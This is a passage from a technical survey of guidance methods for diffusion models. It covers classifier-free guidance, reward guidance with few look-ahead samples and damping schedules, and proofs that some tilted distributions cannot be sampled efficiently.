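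The sampler with fresh noise has a useful interpretation. At each step it moves along the guided score, which splits into two parts:

(1+w) s_σ(x | y) − w s_σ(x) = ½ s_σ(x | y) + ½ [(1+2w) s_σ(x | y) − 2w s_σ(x)].

The first part, together with the usual rescaling, is a deterministic step of plain conditional sampling. It lowers the noise level and acts as a predictor. The second part, together with the fresh noise, is a step of Langevin dynamics, which samples a distribution by repeatedly moving a little along its score and adding noise. This step acts as a corrector, and its target distribution is the noised distribution tilted with weight 2w, twice the weight the user chose.

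One corrector step per noise level is not enough to reach that distribution, so guidance only roughly tracks it as the noise falls. Bradley and Nakkiran's interpretation suggests running the corrector with weight w instead of 2w and taking many steps at each noise level. As σ approaches 0, the order of tilting and adding noise stops mattering, so a corrector that has time to converge ends at the intended tilted distribution. This is slow because Langevin dynamics moves very slowly between separate modes. The interpretation also doesn't cover deterministic guidance, which is more common in practice. Bradley and Nakkiran leave open why deterministic and stochastic guidance look so similar on images when they differ so much in this example.

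### A coarser unconditional model

In all the calculations so far, the unconditional distribution is the true mixture of the classes, so it is at least as complex as any one class. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, argue that in trained networks the unconditional distribution is simpler than the conditional ones. Unconditional samples look much worse than conditional ones, which suggests that the unconditional network has learned only a rough outline of the data. Some variants of guidance replace the unconditional model with a deliberately weakened conditional one.

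Their model represents the unconditional distribution by a single Gaussian with mean μ̄ and covariance Σ. The conditional distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with the same covariance, weights π_k, and means μ_k all equally far from μ̄ in units of Σ. If n is the dimension, the deterministic sampler produces exactly the density

W(x) · Σ_k π_k N(x; μ̄ + (1+w)(μ_k − μ̄), (1+w)Σ),

with W(x) = (1+w)^(n/2) exp(−w‖z(x)‖²/(2(1+w))).

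Here the Σ with index k is a sum over the modes, N is the Gaussian density, and z(x) is the initial noise that leads to the output x. The length of z(x) is again in units of Σ.

If μ̄ = 0, the unconditional velocity is zero, so guidance multiplies the conditional velocity by 1 + w. This faster flow would be exact for a mixture whose means and covariance are 1 + w times as large if the initial noise also had covariance (1+w)Σ. The sampler starts with covariance Σ instead, so large noise values are too rare, and W corrects the density for this.

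The formula predicts that the features distinguishing each mode from the unconditional average grow by a factor of 1 + w. It also predicts that samples concentrate around the output the sampler would produce from zero initial noise, because W is largest there.

Suppose the modes are at −3 and +3 with variance 1, the unconditional model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and w = 4. The magnified modes are at ±15, but the pull toward the zero-noise output at 0 brings the median of the right-hand mode back to 13.4. The product p(x | y)^(1+w) p(x)^(−w), which guidance nominally targets, also has its modes at ±15. The magnification in this model therefore comes from the coarse unconditional Gaussian, and even a perfect sampler of the product would produce it.

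Pfrommer and colleagues also conclude that the collapse toward the zero-noise output has a limit, because they bound W from below by a bell curve whose width doesn't shrink to zero as w grows. This gives small modes limited protection, since the modes move apart as w grows. Suppose two well-separated modes on a line have 60 and 40 per cent of the conditional distribution. The same derivation gives the larger mode a share of Φ(0.253 √(1+w)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This share is 71 per cent at w = 4 and 82 per cent at w = 12, and it tends to 100 per cent as w grows. Guidance still collapses more slowly than its nominal target, which would give the larger mode 88 per cent at w = 4.

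The exact solution depends on the shared covariance. Pfrommer and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic because the unconditional distribution should be much broader than the conditional one. They add that better unconditional models could make this analysis obsolete.

### More classes and more dimensions

With two classes on a line, each class always has a direction that leads away from the other. *Angle Domain Guidance* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) makes this condition precise for mixtures of Gaussians with equal covariance. It defines a surface class as one whose mean lies on a hyperplane with all the other class means strictly on one side. For such a class, it proves that a guided sample always ends farther out than an unguided sample from the same initial noise. It also shows that the guided score points toward lower class density in a region just outside the class mean, and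 that this region grows with w.

Both classes in a two-class example are surface classes, so results from such examples need not carry over to a class surrounded by others. Bradley and Nakkiran simulated three clusters at −3, 0 and 3 with w = 2. Deterministic guidance toward either outer cluster gave a lopsided distribution, while guidance toward the middle one gave a symmetric distribution, because its neighbours push equally from both sides. The drift to an outer edge is therefore not universal, but it may still be common in high dimensions, where it takes many neighbours to surround a class. If there are at most d + 1 class means in general position in d dimensions, every class is a surface class. A thousand classes in several thousand dimensions can easily meet this condition.

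High dimension can also reduce the error. In *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) analyse two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with the distance between their means proportional to √d and the variance within each class fixed. Sampling then has two stages. In the first, the sample's class is still undetermined, and guidance pushes it toward the chosen one. In the second, the class is determined and the conditional and unconditional scores coincide, so the guidance term vanishes. All the detail within the class forms in the second stage. As d tends to infinity, the guided output matches the plain conditional distribution for every w. The tilted distribution is also the same in this limit, because the classes no longer overlap. At finite d, they find a relative overshoot of order 1/√d and a reduced variance. In their simulations with weights up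 to 15, the overshoot is clear at d = 2 and practically absent at d = 200.

This result depends on the sampler. Pavasovic and colleagues add fresh noise during sampling, which gradually erases the displacement from the first stage, whereas the deterministic sampler keeps it. For class means at ±m and variance 1, the earlier equation still describes motion along m if a runs up to |m| instead of 1. At w = 4, the median overshoots the class mean by about 1.56 standard deviations, however large d is. This overshoot is negligible compared with the distance between the classes, but not with the width of the class.

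The limit also cannot explain why people use guidance. In practice, changing w affects both the quality and the diversity of images, but it would affect neither if guidance returned the plain conditional distribution at every w, as it does in the limit. Real prompts may be far from the limit because many specify details, such as a colour or a pose, that the sampler settles late. Pavasovic and colleagues acknowledge that when data has classes and subclasses, the sampler can commit to them at several different times.

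### Masked models for discrete data

Diffusion models for text and other discrete data often hide tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise, and generate by revealing them. Guidance multiplies the conditional rate at which tokens appear, raised to the power 1 + w, by the unconditional rate, raised to the power −w. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) solves this process exactly. With a single token, the guided process samples the tilted distribution for every w. Guidance therefore has no effect on classes that do not overlap, unlike in the continuous case.

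With two tokens, guidance is no longer exact. When the process reveals the first token, the second is still hidden, so guidance tilts the first token's marginal distribution, which is not the same as taking the marginal of the tilted pair. Suppose one class contains "red apple" and "ripe pear" with equal probability, and an equally likely second class contains only "red car". The classes share no phrase, so tilting towards the first class keeps its two phrases at 50 per cent each. But "red" is more likely in the second class, so guidance rarely reveals it first. At w = 4, the formula of He and colleagues gives "ripe pear" 66 per cent of the samples. As in the continuous case, guidance favours outputs whose unfinished versions are easy to tell apart from the other class.

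### Guidance as a means to better output

Many users of guidance would not mind that it misses the tilted distribution, because they chose w by how the results looked. Ho and Salimans present guidance as a trade-off between the quality of individual images and their variety, similar to low-temperature sampling in other generative models. *CACFG* (2026) notes that guidance improves perceived quality despite using the wrong score. Plain conditional sampling is the theoretically correct way to follow a prompt, but Bradley and Nakkiran point out that it tends to produce incoherent images that do not match the prompt, even with large models.

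They separate two possible reasons for the improvement. The first is that guidance, even with perfect scores, would distort the distribution in a way people like, for instance by favouring isolated subjects over the cluttered scenes common in web data. The exact calculations describe this kind of distortion. The second is that guidance reduces the errors caused by imperfect networks. Bradley and Nakkiran illustrate the second reason with a class made of twelve narrow clusters, one of which holds nearly half the probability. A small network learned the scores well near the large cluster and badly elsewhere. Without guidance, its samples differed visibly from those generated with exact scores. At w = 2, both sets of samples concentrated around the large cluster and differed less.

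Guidance can therefore reduce or worsen the effect of score errors. A moderate weight can keep samples in regions where the network is accurate, while a very large one can move them to regions where it has learned nothing. Only the second effect has been proved, and only for extremely large weights, so the calculations do not determine which w gives the best images.

These errors matter more when someone uses the samples to estimate probabilities. In the example with modes of 60 and 40 per cent, a researcher who counts guided samples at w = 4 would estimate the larger mode's probability as 71 per cent instead of 60, and drawing more samples would not correct the error.

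## Exact calculations for reward guidance with few look-ahead samples

The error in look-ahead guidance comes from estimating h_σ(x), the average exponentiated reward, with only k draws. Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate the effect exactly when the base distribution is Gaussian and the reward is quadratic. Reward hacking occurs even in this example, which has neither a complex neural reward function nor biases from diffusion training, the causes that earlier researchers had proposed.

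### A Gaussian base and a quadratic reward

Let the base distribution be a Gaussian with mean m and variance s², and let the reward be r(x) = −(x − b)², which is highest at b. The two formulas below depend on λ only through u = λs². Multiplying the Gaussian by exp(λ r(x)) gives another Gaussian, so the exact tilted distribution has

- mean m + [2u/(1+2u)] (b − m)
- variance s²/(1+2u).

The mean covers a fraction of the distance from m to b. The fraction approaches 1 as λ grows but never reaches it.

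For look-ahead guidance, Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse the deterministic sampler. They first prove, under regularity conditions, that the randomness of the draws averages out as the steps shrink, so that the sampler follows the average of the estimated gradient. Smaller steps therefore remove the noise in the estimate but leave its bias. With one draw per step, the final distribution is again Gaussian, with

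- mean m + G(u) (b − m), where G(u) = 2√u e^(−u) ∫₀^√u e^(y²) dy
- variance s² e^(−2u).

In several dimensions, the same formulas hold along each principal direction of the base covariance.

The factor G(u) passes 1 at u ≈ 0.854, and from there on the average output lies beyond the reward's own peak. The overshoot is largest near u = 2.3, at 28 per cent of the distance from m to b, and then slowly shrinks. The variance falls exponentially in λ, whereas the correct variance falls only like 1/λ. For a standard Gaussian base and the reward −(x − 3)², the formulas give:

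| λ | Exact mean | One-sample mean | Exact variance | One-sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.17 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.23 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 3.78 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

At λ = 1, half of the guided outputs exceed 3.23. Fewer than 2 per cent of samples from the tilted distribution exceed that value, as do about 1 in 1,600 samples from the base distribution. Moving an output from 3.23 back to 3 would increase both its plausibility and its reward, so no trade-off between them could justify this result.

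### Why one sample overshoots

The worked case is simple enough to follow through the sampler. Given a noisy point x, the possible clean outputs have mean ax and variance σ², where a = √(1−σ²) is the signal level. A standard Gaussian stays the same when noised, so without guidance the deterministic sampler leaves every point where it started. With guidance, as a rises from 0 to 1, the point moves according to

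- exact guidance: dx/da = 2λ(3 − ax) / (1 + 2λσ²)
- one-sample guidance: dx/da = 2λ(3 − ax).

The two differ only in the denominator. Exact guidance weights the possible clean outputs by their exponentiated reward. While σ is large, some of those outputs already lie near 3, so a small push is enough. On average, one-sample guidance weights them equally, and its push depends on the full distance between 3 and their mean ax. At λ = 1, it starts out three times as strong as exact guidance.

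The push reverses only once x exceeds 3/a, and 3/a stays above 3 until the end. The average point passes 3 while σ² is still about 0.56, rises to 3.25, and falls back only to 3.23 before the process ends.

As with classifier-free guidance, the result depends on the sampler. Solving the corresponding equation for the sampler that adds fresh noise gives a mean of 3(1 − e^(−2λ)) and a variance of (1 − e^(−4λ))/(4λ). The mean never passes the peak, and for large λ the variance is about half the correct one instead of exponentially small. The table compares the results at λ = 1 and includes the objective that the tilted distribution maximises.

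| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Average reward | KL from base | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.00 | 1.00 | −10.00 | 0.00 | −10.00 |
| Exact tilt | 2.00 | 0.33 | −1.33 | 2.22 | −3.55 |
| One sample, fresh noise | 2.59 | 0.25 | −0.41 | 3.69 | −4.10 |
| One sample, deterministic | 3.23 | 0.14 | −0.19 | 5.78 | −5.97 |

Both versions of one-sample guidance achieve higher reward than the exact tilt, but they lose diversity and score worse on the objective. Only the deterministic sampler overshoots the peak.

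One-sample guidance on average follows the gradient of the plain average reward. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi et al., 2026) shows that this direction gives the largest immediate gain in reward minus penalty if the sampler adds fresh noise and runs unguided afterwards. The paper also proves that, over a whole run, the gain in expected reward is exactly twice the penalty, defined as 1/λ times the KL divergence between guided and unguided paths. In the worked case, the reward rises by 9.59 and the penalty is 4.79. The method therefore always improves on the base model, but a sequence of locally best steps need not end at the best distribution. In this case, it ends 0.55 short of the optimum.

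Flow map reward guidance follows a single deterministic path to a clean output. Its average output never passes the peak, but its variance also shrinks exponentially. With λ = 1 in the formulas of Dandapanthula and Boffi, its mean is 2.87 and its variance is 0.002, although λ scales the gradient differently in this method.

### How much more samples help

Averaging more draws brings the estimate closer to the true h, but the improvement can be very slow. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that k-sample and one-sample guidance, started from the same noise, produce outputs that differ by at most a constant times √(log k).

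In the proof, each look-ahead sample is the mean ax plus σ times a standard Gaussian draw. The k-sample gradient equals the one-sample gradient plus a correction proportional to a weighted average of the k draws, with higher-reward samples weighted more. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest draw, and the expected maximum of k standard Gaussians is at most √(2 log k). In the worked case, the two gradients therefore differ by at most 2λaσ√(2 log k). Adding up these differences over the run gives the bound on the outputs.

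The constant does not depend on the reward's peak b, but the error grows in proportion to the distance from the base mean to b. For a standard Gaussian base at λ = 1, the one-sample mean overshoots the correct mean by 0.41b, and using k samples can move it by at most 0.77√(2 log k). Reaching the correct mean therefore requires k to be at least about exp(0.14 b²), which is 1.5 million samples at every step when b = 10. In d dimensions, b² becomes the squared distance to the peak, so if the peak lies one standard deviation away in each direction, the required k is exponential in d.

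At b = 3, however, the same calculation shows only that at least four samples are needed, or at least twelve with the exact expected maximum in place of √(2 log k). Dandapanthula and Boffi's claim that exponentially many samples are needed therefore holds for distant peaks but may not hold for near ones. Their theorem also gives no error rate. It limits how far k samples can move the output from the one-sample result, but it does not show that they move it that far or measure the remaining distance to the tilted distribution.

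In *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) prove that, under regularity assumptions and with a sampler that adds fresh noise, the Wasserstein-2 distance to the tilted distribution is at most C(1/√K + 1/k). Here K is the number of sampling steps, k is the number of look-ahead samples, and C grows exponentially with the dimension. The two results are compatible, since an error that eventually falls like 1/k can remain large until k is exponentially large. In two dimensions, they find that more samples clearly help. They steer a mixture of Gaussians toward a noisy linear measurement, a problem with a known answer, and even two to four samples beat DPS.

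### A damped reward schedule

In the worked case, one-sample guidance lacks only the denominator 1 + 2λσ², and the sampler can supply it. For a base variance s², the possible clean outputs at noise level σ have variance

v_σ = s²σ² / (σ² + (1−σ²)s²).

Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore replace the constant λ with

λ_σ = λ / (1 + 2λ v_σ).

In the worked case at λ = 1, this damped schedule starts at 1/3 and rises to 1 as the noise disappears. With it, one draw per step gives the exact guidance on average, without extra computation.

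A smaller constant λ cannot correct both the mean and the variance. Lowering it from 1 to 0.55 gives the deterministic sampler the correct variance of 0.33, but the mean is then 2.32 instead of 2. Changing the amount of fresh noise in the look-ahead process doesn't work either. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that the final output stays correlated with the initial noise when the process uses less fresh noise than the theory requires. The guidance then moves the mean too little and leaves too much variance, even if h is evaluated exactly. These errors partly offset the one-sample error, but no practical noise schedule cancels it.

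The damped schedule is exact if the base distribution is a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and the reward is −‖x − b‖². If the variances differ between directions, each direction needs its own schedule. For example, with λ = 1 and variances of 4 and 0.25, the correct factors at the start of sampling are 1/9 and 2/3, respectively.

The right amount of damping also depends on how the reward curves. For a linear reward and a Gaussian base, Takakura and colleagues show that look-ahead guidance has no bias at any k, because each sample gives the same gradient. Damping therefore introduces an error. With the reward r(x) = x, a standard Gaussian base and λ = 1, the correct mean is 1, but the damped deterministic sampler gives 0.47. A reward that curves upward would need stronger guidance, because the same derivation then divides by a number below 1.

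Because learned rewards have no single known curvature and real data have no single variance, Dandapanthula and Boffi tune s in their tests on the image generator FLUX.1, with s = 0 meaning no damping. In simulations on mixtures of two Gaussians at λ = 3, one-sample guidance bunched the outputs near the reward's peak, and damping restored a spread close to the correct one. It also did so with unequal mode weights and with tilted covariances. For a reward with two separate peaks, damping only partly corrected the bunching.

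### Choosing between modes

Damping corrects the distribution within a mode, but the tilted distribution also shifts probability between modes, and a small number of look-ahead samples can miss this shift entirely. As with the one-in-a-million output earlier, all k samples may miss a rare mode with a high reward. The estimated gradient then reflects only the reward's slope in the current mode.

Dandapanthula and Boffi prove a stark version of this failure. The base distribution consists of two equally weighted Gaussians centred at μ and −μ, and the reward is 0 for x ≥ 0 and −R for x < 0. The probability that the final output is non-negative is

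- 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) under the exact tilt
- 1/2 under look-ahead guidance, for every finite k
- 1 − 2^(−n) for best-of-n, which runs the guided sampler n times and keeps the output with the highest reward.

The second result follows because the reward is flat everywhere except at the jump. A look-ahead sample lands exactly on the jump with probability zero, so every estimated gradient is zero and the guided sampler behaves like the base sampler. The third result follows because best-of-n fails only when all n outputs are negative. In a simulation with modes at ±5 and λR = 5, one-sample guidance ended in the better mode 50.2 per cent of the time, and keeping the best of four outputs raised this to 93.1 per cent.

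Best-of-n picks the better mode, but it does not reproduce the tilt. Only the ranking of the rewards affects its choice, so its success probability is the same for every λ and R:

| λR | Exact tilt | Guidance, any k | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.938 | 0.996 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.938 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.938 | 0.996 |

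The two agree when n = log₂(1 + e^(λR)), which is about 3.1 for λR = 2 and 7.2 for λR = 5. A larger n favors the better mode more than the tilted distribution does, and as n grows the worse mode disappears even if its reward is only slightly lower. Dandapanthula and Boffi recommend combining damping with best-of-n, but the combination approximates the tilted distribution only if n is matched to the reward gap, which users rarely know in advance.

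### Rewards with and without a slope

The result of exactly 1/2 depends on the jump in the reward. If a very steep but smooth ramp replaces the jump, the average one-sample gradient is the gradient of the average reward, which points toward the better mode. As the ramp narrows, this average gradient approaches a nonzero limit, λR times the gradient of the probability that the clean output is non-negative. With infinitely small steps, guidance would therefore favour the better mode for any ramp, however steep, and would have no effect only when the reward actually jumps. With a realistic number of steps, a steep ramp is still a problem, because very few look-ahead samples land on it and those that do produce very large gradients.

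Dandapanthula and Boffi also tried a smooth reward, a bell-shaped bump centred at 3, on the same mixture. They acknowledge that guidance then sent more outputs to the positive mode. The theorem therefore shows that look-ahead guidance can fail completely at choosing modes, but not that it always fails. Yes-or-no rewards, such as whether a molecule passes a test, are the closest practical match to the theorem's assumptions.

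The theorem also covers only methods that differentiate the reward. A sampler can instead use the earlier Tweedie reading and estimate the denoiser's average under the tilted distribution by weighting its look-ahead samples by exp(λr), which requires no gradient of the reward. Potaptchik and colleagues use this estimator alongside the gradient-based one.

In the two-point example, with outputs −1 and +1, this estimator can give a correction where differentiation gives zero. At x = 0, when the reward gap is large, its average correction with k samples is 1 − 2^(1−k) times the exact one. A single sample gives no guidance on average because its weight cancels. Two samples give half the correction, and eight give 99 per cent. But the noisy point x = 0 is a favourable case because both outputs are equally likely there. Once the sampler has moved toward the worse mode, the estimator again needs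 enough draws to find the better one.

Takakura and colleagues tested estimators of this kind on a mixture with modes at ±3 and a reward of 10 for non-negative outputs. Finite-sample estimates of exact guidance sometimes failed to steer outputs to the mode at +3. Following the gradient of the average reward, also estimated from reward values alone, steered outputs to that mode, but they did not match the tilted distribution.

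Potaptchik and colleagues used a classifier to define a target mixture of handwritten digit images, with the digits in unequal proportions. DPS produced far too many of the most common digit. Both look-ahead estimators approached the correct proportions as k increased, and the gradient-based one did better. A classifier's output changes smoothly with the image, so its gradient can carry information about which digit to choose.

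## Proofs that some tilted distributions cannot be sampled efficiently

The errors described so far come from particular guidance methods, and many of them shrink with more computation, for example from extra look-ahead samples. However, researchers have proved that, unless widely held conjectures are false, no polynomial-time algorithm samples the tilted distribution correctly in every case, even if the base distribution is easy to sample and the reward is a simple quadratic. These proofs set λ = 1, since one can absorb any other value into the reward.

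The proofs also rule out an efficient general formula for the exact guidance term, because this term is hard to compute wherever the tilted distribution is hard to sample. A sampler that could evaluate the term efficiently everywhere would have the exact scores of the tilted distribution. By the guarantee of Chen and colleagues for bounded data, it could then sample that distribution in polynomial time.

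### The conjectures

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The list 1, 2, 3 can, because 1 + 2 = 3. Checking a split takes one addition per number, but there are 2^d ways to assign d numbers to the two groups. PARTITION is also NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

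Samplers use random numbers, so they should be compared with randomised algorithms. The class BPP contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third on every input. Repeating the algorithm enough times and taking the majority answer makes the error probability as small as one likes. Most complexity theorists believe that BPP does not contain all of NP, but nobody has proved it. Some papers write this conjecture in the equivalent form NP ≠ RP, where RP allows errors only when the true answer is yes.

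Cryptography needs the stronger assumption that one-way functions exist. Such a function f is easy to compute, but given f(s) for a random s, no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to f(s). Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. If one-way functions exist, BPP does not contain NP, but nobody knows whether the converse holds.

All the proofs below are reductions. They translate a problem believed to be hard into a base distribution and a reward, then show that a correct sample from the tilted distribution would reveal the solution. An efficient sampler would therefore solve the original problem efficiently.

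### Hiding a one-way function in the data

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) studies inverse problems with m noisy linear measurements of a d-dimensional output. The title refers to posterior sampling with diffusion models in general, not just to the DPS method.

Suppose the base distribution returns the pair (s, f(s)), where s is a random string of ±1s and f is a one-way function. This distribution is easy to sample by drawing s and computing f(s). Now suppose the measurement reveals only f(s). A correct posterior sample must contain a string that f maps to the observed value, so a fast posterior sampler would invert f.

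This first attempt does not show that a network of reasonable size can represent the score. At intermediate noise levels, a noisy point is compatible with a great many pairs, and the score averages over all of them. If no such network can represent it, the difficulty lies in the diffusion model and not in the steering.

Gupta and colleagues close the gap by hiding f(s) in fine detail. The first part of each output is s with a little Gaussian noise added. Each coordinate of the second part follows a bell curve but takes values only on a grid. The grid consists of the multiples of a small spacing ε if the corresponding bit of f(s) is +1, and of those multiples shifted by ε/2 if the bit is −1.

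Noise well above ε blurs both grids into the same bell curve. The two parts of the output are then nearly independent, and the score is easy to compute one coordinate at a time. At lower noise levels, the first part of a noisy point almost always identifies s. The network can then compute f(s), which determines the grid each coordinate uses, and the coordinates are again independent. The two ranges of noise overlap, so a network of polynomial size approximates the score well at every level, and base sampling takes polynomial time.

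To invert f at a value z, one encodes z on the grids, adds measurement noise that is small compared with ε, and passes the result to the posterior sampler. Rounding the first part of the sampler's output to signs gives a candidate for s. The sampler may fail on one measurement in ten, and on the others its outputs need only lie within 0.1 of correct samples, except with probability 0.1. Even with these errors, the candidate inverts f at z at least a quarter of the time, which no polynomial-time algorithm can do if f is one-way. The proof also applies to typical measurements, obtained by measuring a random sample, and not just to a few contrived ones.

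Rejection sampling is a simple algorithm that is correct but slow. It draws x from the base distribution, accepts it with probability exp(−‖Mx − y‖²/(2s²)), where s now stands for the noise level of the measurement, and repeats until it accepts a draw. For most measurements, it needs at most about (C/s)^m draws for some constant C. If one draw in ten agrees with each measurement, independently of the others, then 50 measurements require about 10⁵⁰ draws.

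Gupta and colleagues prove that no general method can be much faster than rejection sampling if some one-way function takes exponential time to invert. Under that assumption, some posterior sampling problems take at least 2^(cm) steps for a constant c > 0. Rejection sampling solves them in about 2^(C′m log log d) steps, for another constant C′, and log log d is below 3 even when d is a million. The same limits apply to particle methods, which run many partial generations at once and copy or drop them by weight. If one-way functions exist, a polynomial number of particles is not enough in general, and under the stronger assumption of exponential inversion time, these methods need exponentially many.

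### Ising models as tilted distributions

The reward in an inverse problem with m independent measurements varies in m independent directions, so it is a negative quadratic of rank m. The lower bound of Gupta and colleagues grows with m, so it does not rule out efficient sampling when m is fixed. Their construction is also complicated, because the hard distribution must have scores that a network can represent. *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (Bruna and Han, 2024) avoids this complication by using a simpler base distribution.

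The base distribution is uniform on {±1}^d, the corners of a hypercube. The coordinates are independent, so the denoiser applies the tanh formula from the two-point example to each one separately. The exact score therefore has a closed form at every noise level.

Adding the quadratic reward ½ xᵀJx turns this distribution into an Ising model, which physicists introduced to describe magnets. Each coordinate of x represents an atom's spin. The entry J_ij of the symmetric matrix J is positive if atoms i and j tend to have the same spin and negative if they tend to have opposite spins. An algorithm that could steer toward any quadratic reward could sample any Ising model, which earlier work had shown to be intractable in general.

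The sign of the quadratic has no effect on the hypercube. Every coordinate satisfies x_i² = 1, so adding the same number to each diagonal entry of J changes all rewards by the same amount and leaves the distribution unchanged. The difficulty of sampling depends on the spread between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of J. If the spread is below 1, Glauber dynamics, a simple algorithm that repeatedly redraws one spin given the others, samples the model quickly.

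The NP-hardness results that Bruna and Han cite apply when the spread exceeds 2. For spreads between 1 and 2, Bruna and Han had only weaker evidence, based on the limits of algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials. Galanis, Kalavasis and Kandiros (2024), in *On Sampling from Ising Models with Spectral Constraints*, closed this gap by proving hardness for every spread above 1.

In an inverse problem, J is −MᵀM/s². If the measurements miss some direction, the spread exceeds 1 when the noise in the best-measured direction is smaller than the natural variation of the data there. Many useful instruments meet this condition. Hard cases are then possible, but not every measurement matrix that meets the condition is hard. For symmetric matrices with random Gaussian entries, Bruna and Han report a weaker result, which applies once the spread exceeds 4 and rules out only "stable" algorithms,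 whose output distribution changes smoothly with J.

Bruna and Han extend the hardness result from the isolated points of the hypercube, which real data do not resemble, to some smooth distributions. They replace each corner with a narrow Gaussian whose variance shrinks faster than 1/√d. A posterior sampler with total variation error ε for this smooth distribution would give a sampler for the Ising model with error at most 1.1ε. However, the smooth distribution still has 2^d well-separated modes.

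### One direction is enough

The Ising reduction does not settle whether steering becomes easy when the reward varies in only a few directions. Moitra and colleagues prove that steering can be intractable even for a negative quadratic reward of rank 1. Such a reward depends only on w·x and is highest when w·x is zero. It corresponds to one precise linear measurement.

They build on Koehler, Lee and Risteski (2022), in *Sampling Approximately Low-Rank Ising Models*, who had proved the corresponding result for Ising models by a reduction from PARTITION. A sign pattern x in {±1}^d assigns each integer in a list w to one of two groups, and w·x is the difference between the sums of the groups. The split is even exactly when w·x = 0. Moitra and colleagues take the uniform distribution on {±1}^d as the base and use the reward

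r(x) = −(d + 5)(w·x)².

For w = (1, 2, 3), d is 3 and the reward is −8(w·x)². The eight sign patterns form four pairs of opposites, and the two patterns in each pair have the same reward.

| One pattern of each pair | w·x | Reward | Weight relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (+1, −1, +1) | 2 | −32 | e^(−32), about 10^(−14) |
| (−1, +1, +1) | 4 | −128 | e^(−128), about 3 × 10^(−56) |
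| (+1, +1, +1) | 6 | −288 | e^(−288), about 8 × 10^(−126) |

The base distribution gives all eight patterns the same probability. After tilting, (+1, +1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1) share almost all of it, and the other six patterns together have a probability of about 10^(−14). A sample from the tilted distribution therefore solves the puzzle. In general, the reduction works as follows:

1. Write down the reward for the given integers. The base score has a closed form, so one can answer any query that the sampler makes to its score oracle.
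2. Run the supposed polynomial-time sampler, which may have a Wasserstein-2 error of up to 1/4.
3. Round each coordinate of its output to +1 or −1.
4. Compute w·x for the rounded pattern, and answer yes if the result is zero.

If no even split exists, the procedure always answers no. For example, with w = (1, 2, 4), the tilted distribution concentrates on the most nearly even splits, (+1, +1, −1) and its opposite. The two sides of each split sum to 3 and 4, so the check in step 4 fails.

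If an even split exists, the proof must show that the patterns giving uneven splits do not outweigh those giving even ones. The entries of w are integers, so a pattern x that gives an uneven split has |w·x| ≥ 1 and a weight of at most e^(−(d+5)). There are fewer than 2^d such patterns, so their total weight is less than 2^d e^(−(d+5)), which is below 0.01 for every d. At least two patterns give an even split, because the opposite of a solution is also a solution, and each has weight 1. The solutions therefore have at least 200/201 of the probability. The reward includes the factor d + 5 so that the solutions outweigh the exponentially many other patterns.

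The last step accounts for the sampler's error. An output that rounds to the wrong pattern is at least distance 1 from the correct pattern. With a Wasserstein-2 error of 1/4, at most (1/4)² = 1/16 of the probability can move that far. The procedure therefore finds an even split, if one exists, with probability above 0.9. After ten independent runs, the chance of missing it is below 10^(−10). A polynomial-time sampler would thus solve PARTITION in randomised polynomial time and put all of NP inside BPP.

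This result runs against intuition from continuous distributions. The reward is concave, and adding a concave reward to a Gaussian or any other log-concave base keeps the distribution log-concave and easy to sample. Koehler and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the discreteness of the hypercube. The direction of curvature also matters. The convex reward (w·x)² is easy to maximise by giving each coordinate the sign of the corresponding entry of w, but making w·x zero requires the terms to cancel exactly, so no coordinate can be set correctly without considering the others.

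The difficulty also depends on using KL divergence as the penalty. Moitra and colleagues show that concave rewards become tractable if the penalty is instead the squared distance that outputs move.

### How large the reward has to be

PARTITION is hard only when the integers are very large. With 100 integers, all below 1,000, every partial sum of signed integers lies between −100,000 and 100,000. A computer can go through the list and record how many sign patterns lead to each partial sum in a table of about 20 million entries. The table shows whether an even split exists, and working backwards through it gives an exact sample from the tilted distribution. Hard instances need integers whose number of digits grows with d. These integers can be written down in polynomial space, but they make the entries of the reward matrix exponentially large.

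One hundred 30-digit integers correspond to a single measurement accurate to about 30 digits, which is far more precise than any camera or scanner. Moitra and colleagues note that their theorem rules out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in d and the radius of the data, but not those whose running time is also polynomial in the size of the reward matrix. They think an algorithm of the second kind is unlikely to exist, but leave the question open.

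A proof of hardness for rank-1 rewards would need a base distribution other than the hypercube, where the table method works for any rank-1 reward of polynomial size once the entries of w are rounded to a fine grid. The proof would also need an unusual measured value. The bound of Gupta and colleagues shows that rejection sampling takes polynomial time for most values of a single measurement when the noise is no smaller than a fixed power of 1/d. The exceptions are values that are unlikely under the base distribution, for which rejection sampling rejects nearly every draw.

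Koehler and colleagues give further evidence that the size of a negative reward matters. Their algorithm for Ising models on the hypercube takes time exponential in the sum of the sizes of the negative eigenvalues, so even one large negative eigenvalue can make it too slow. The time is only polynomial in the size of the large positive eigenvalues, and the power grows with their number, so the algorithm can still handle a few of them.

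### Positive quadratics and MAX-CUT

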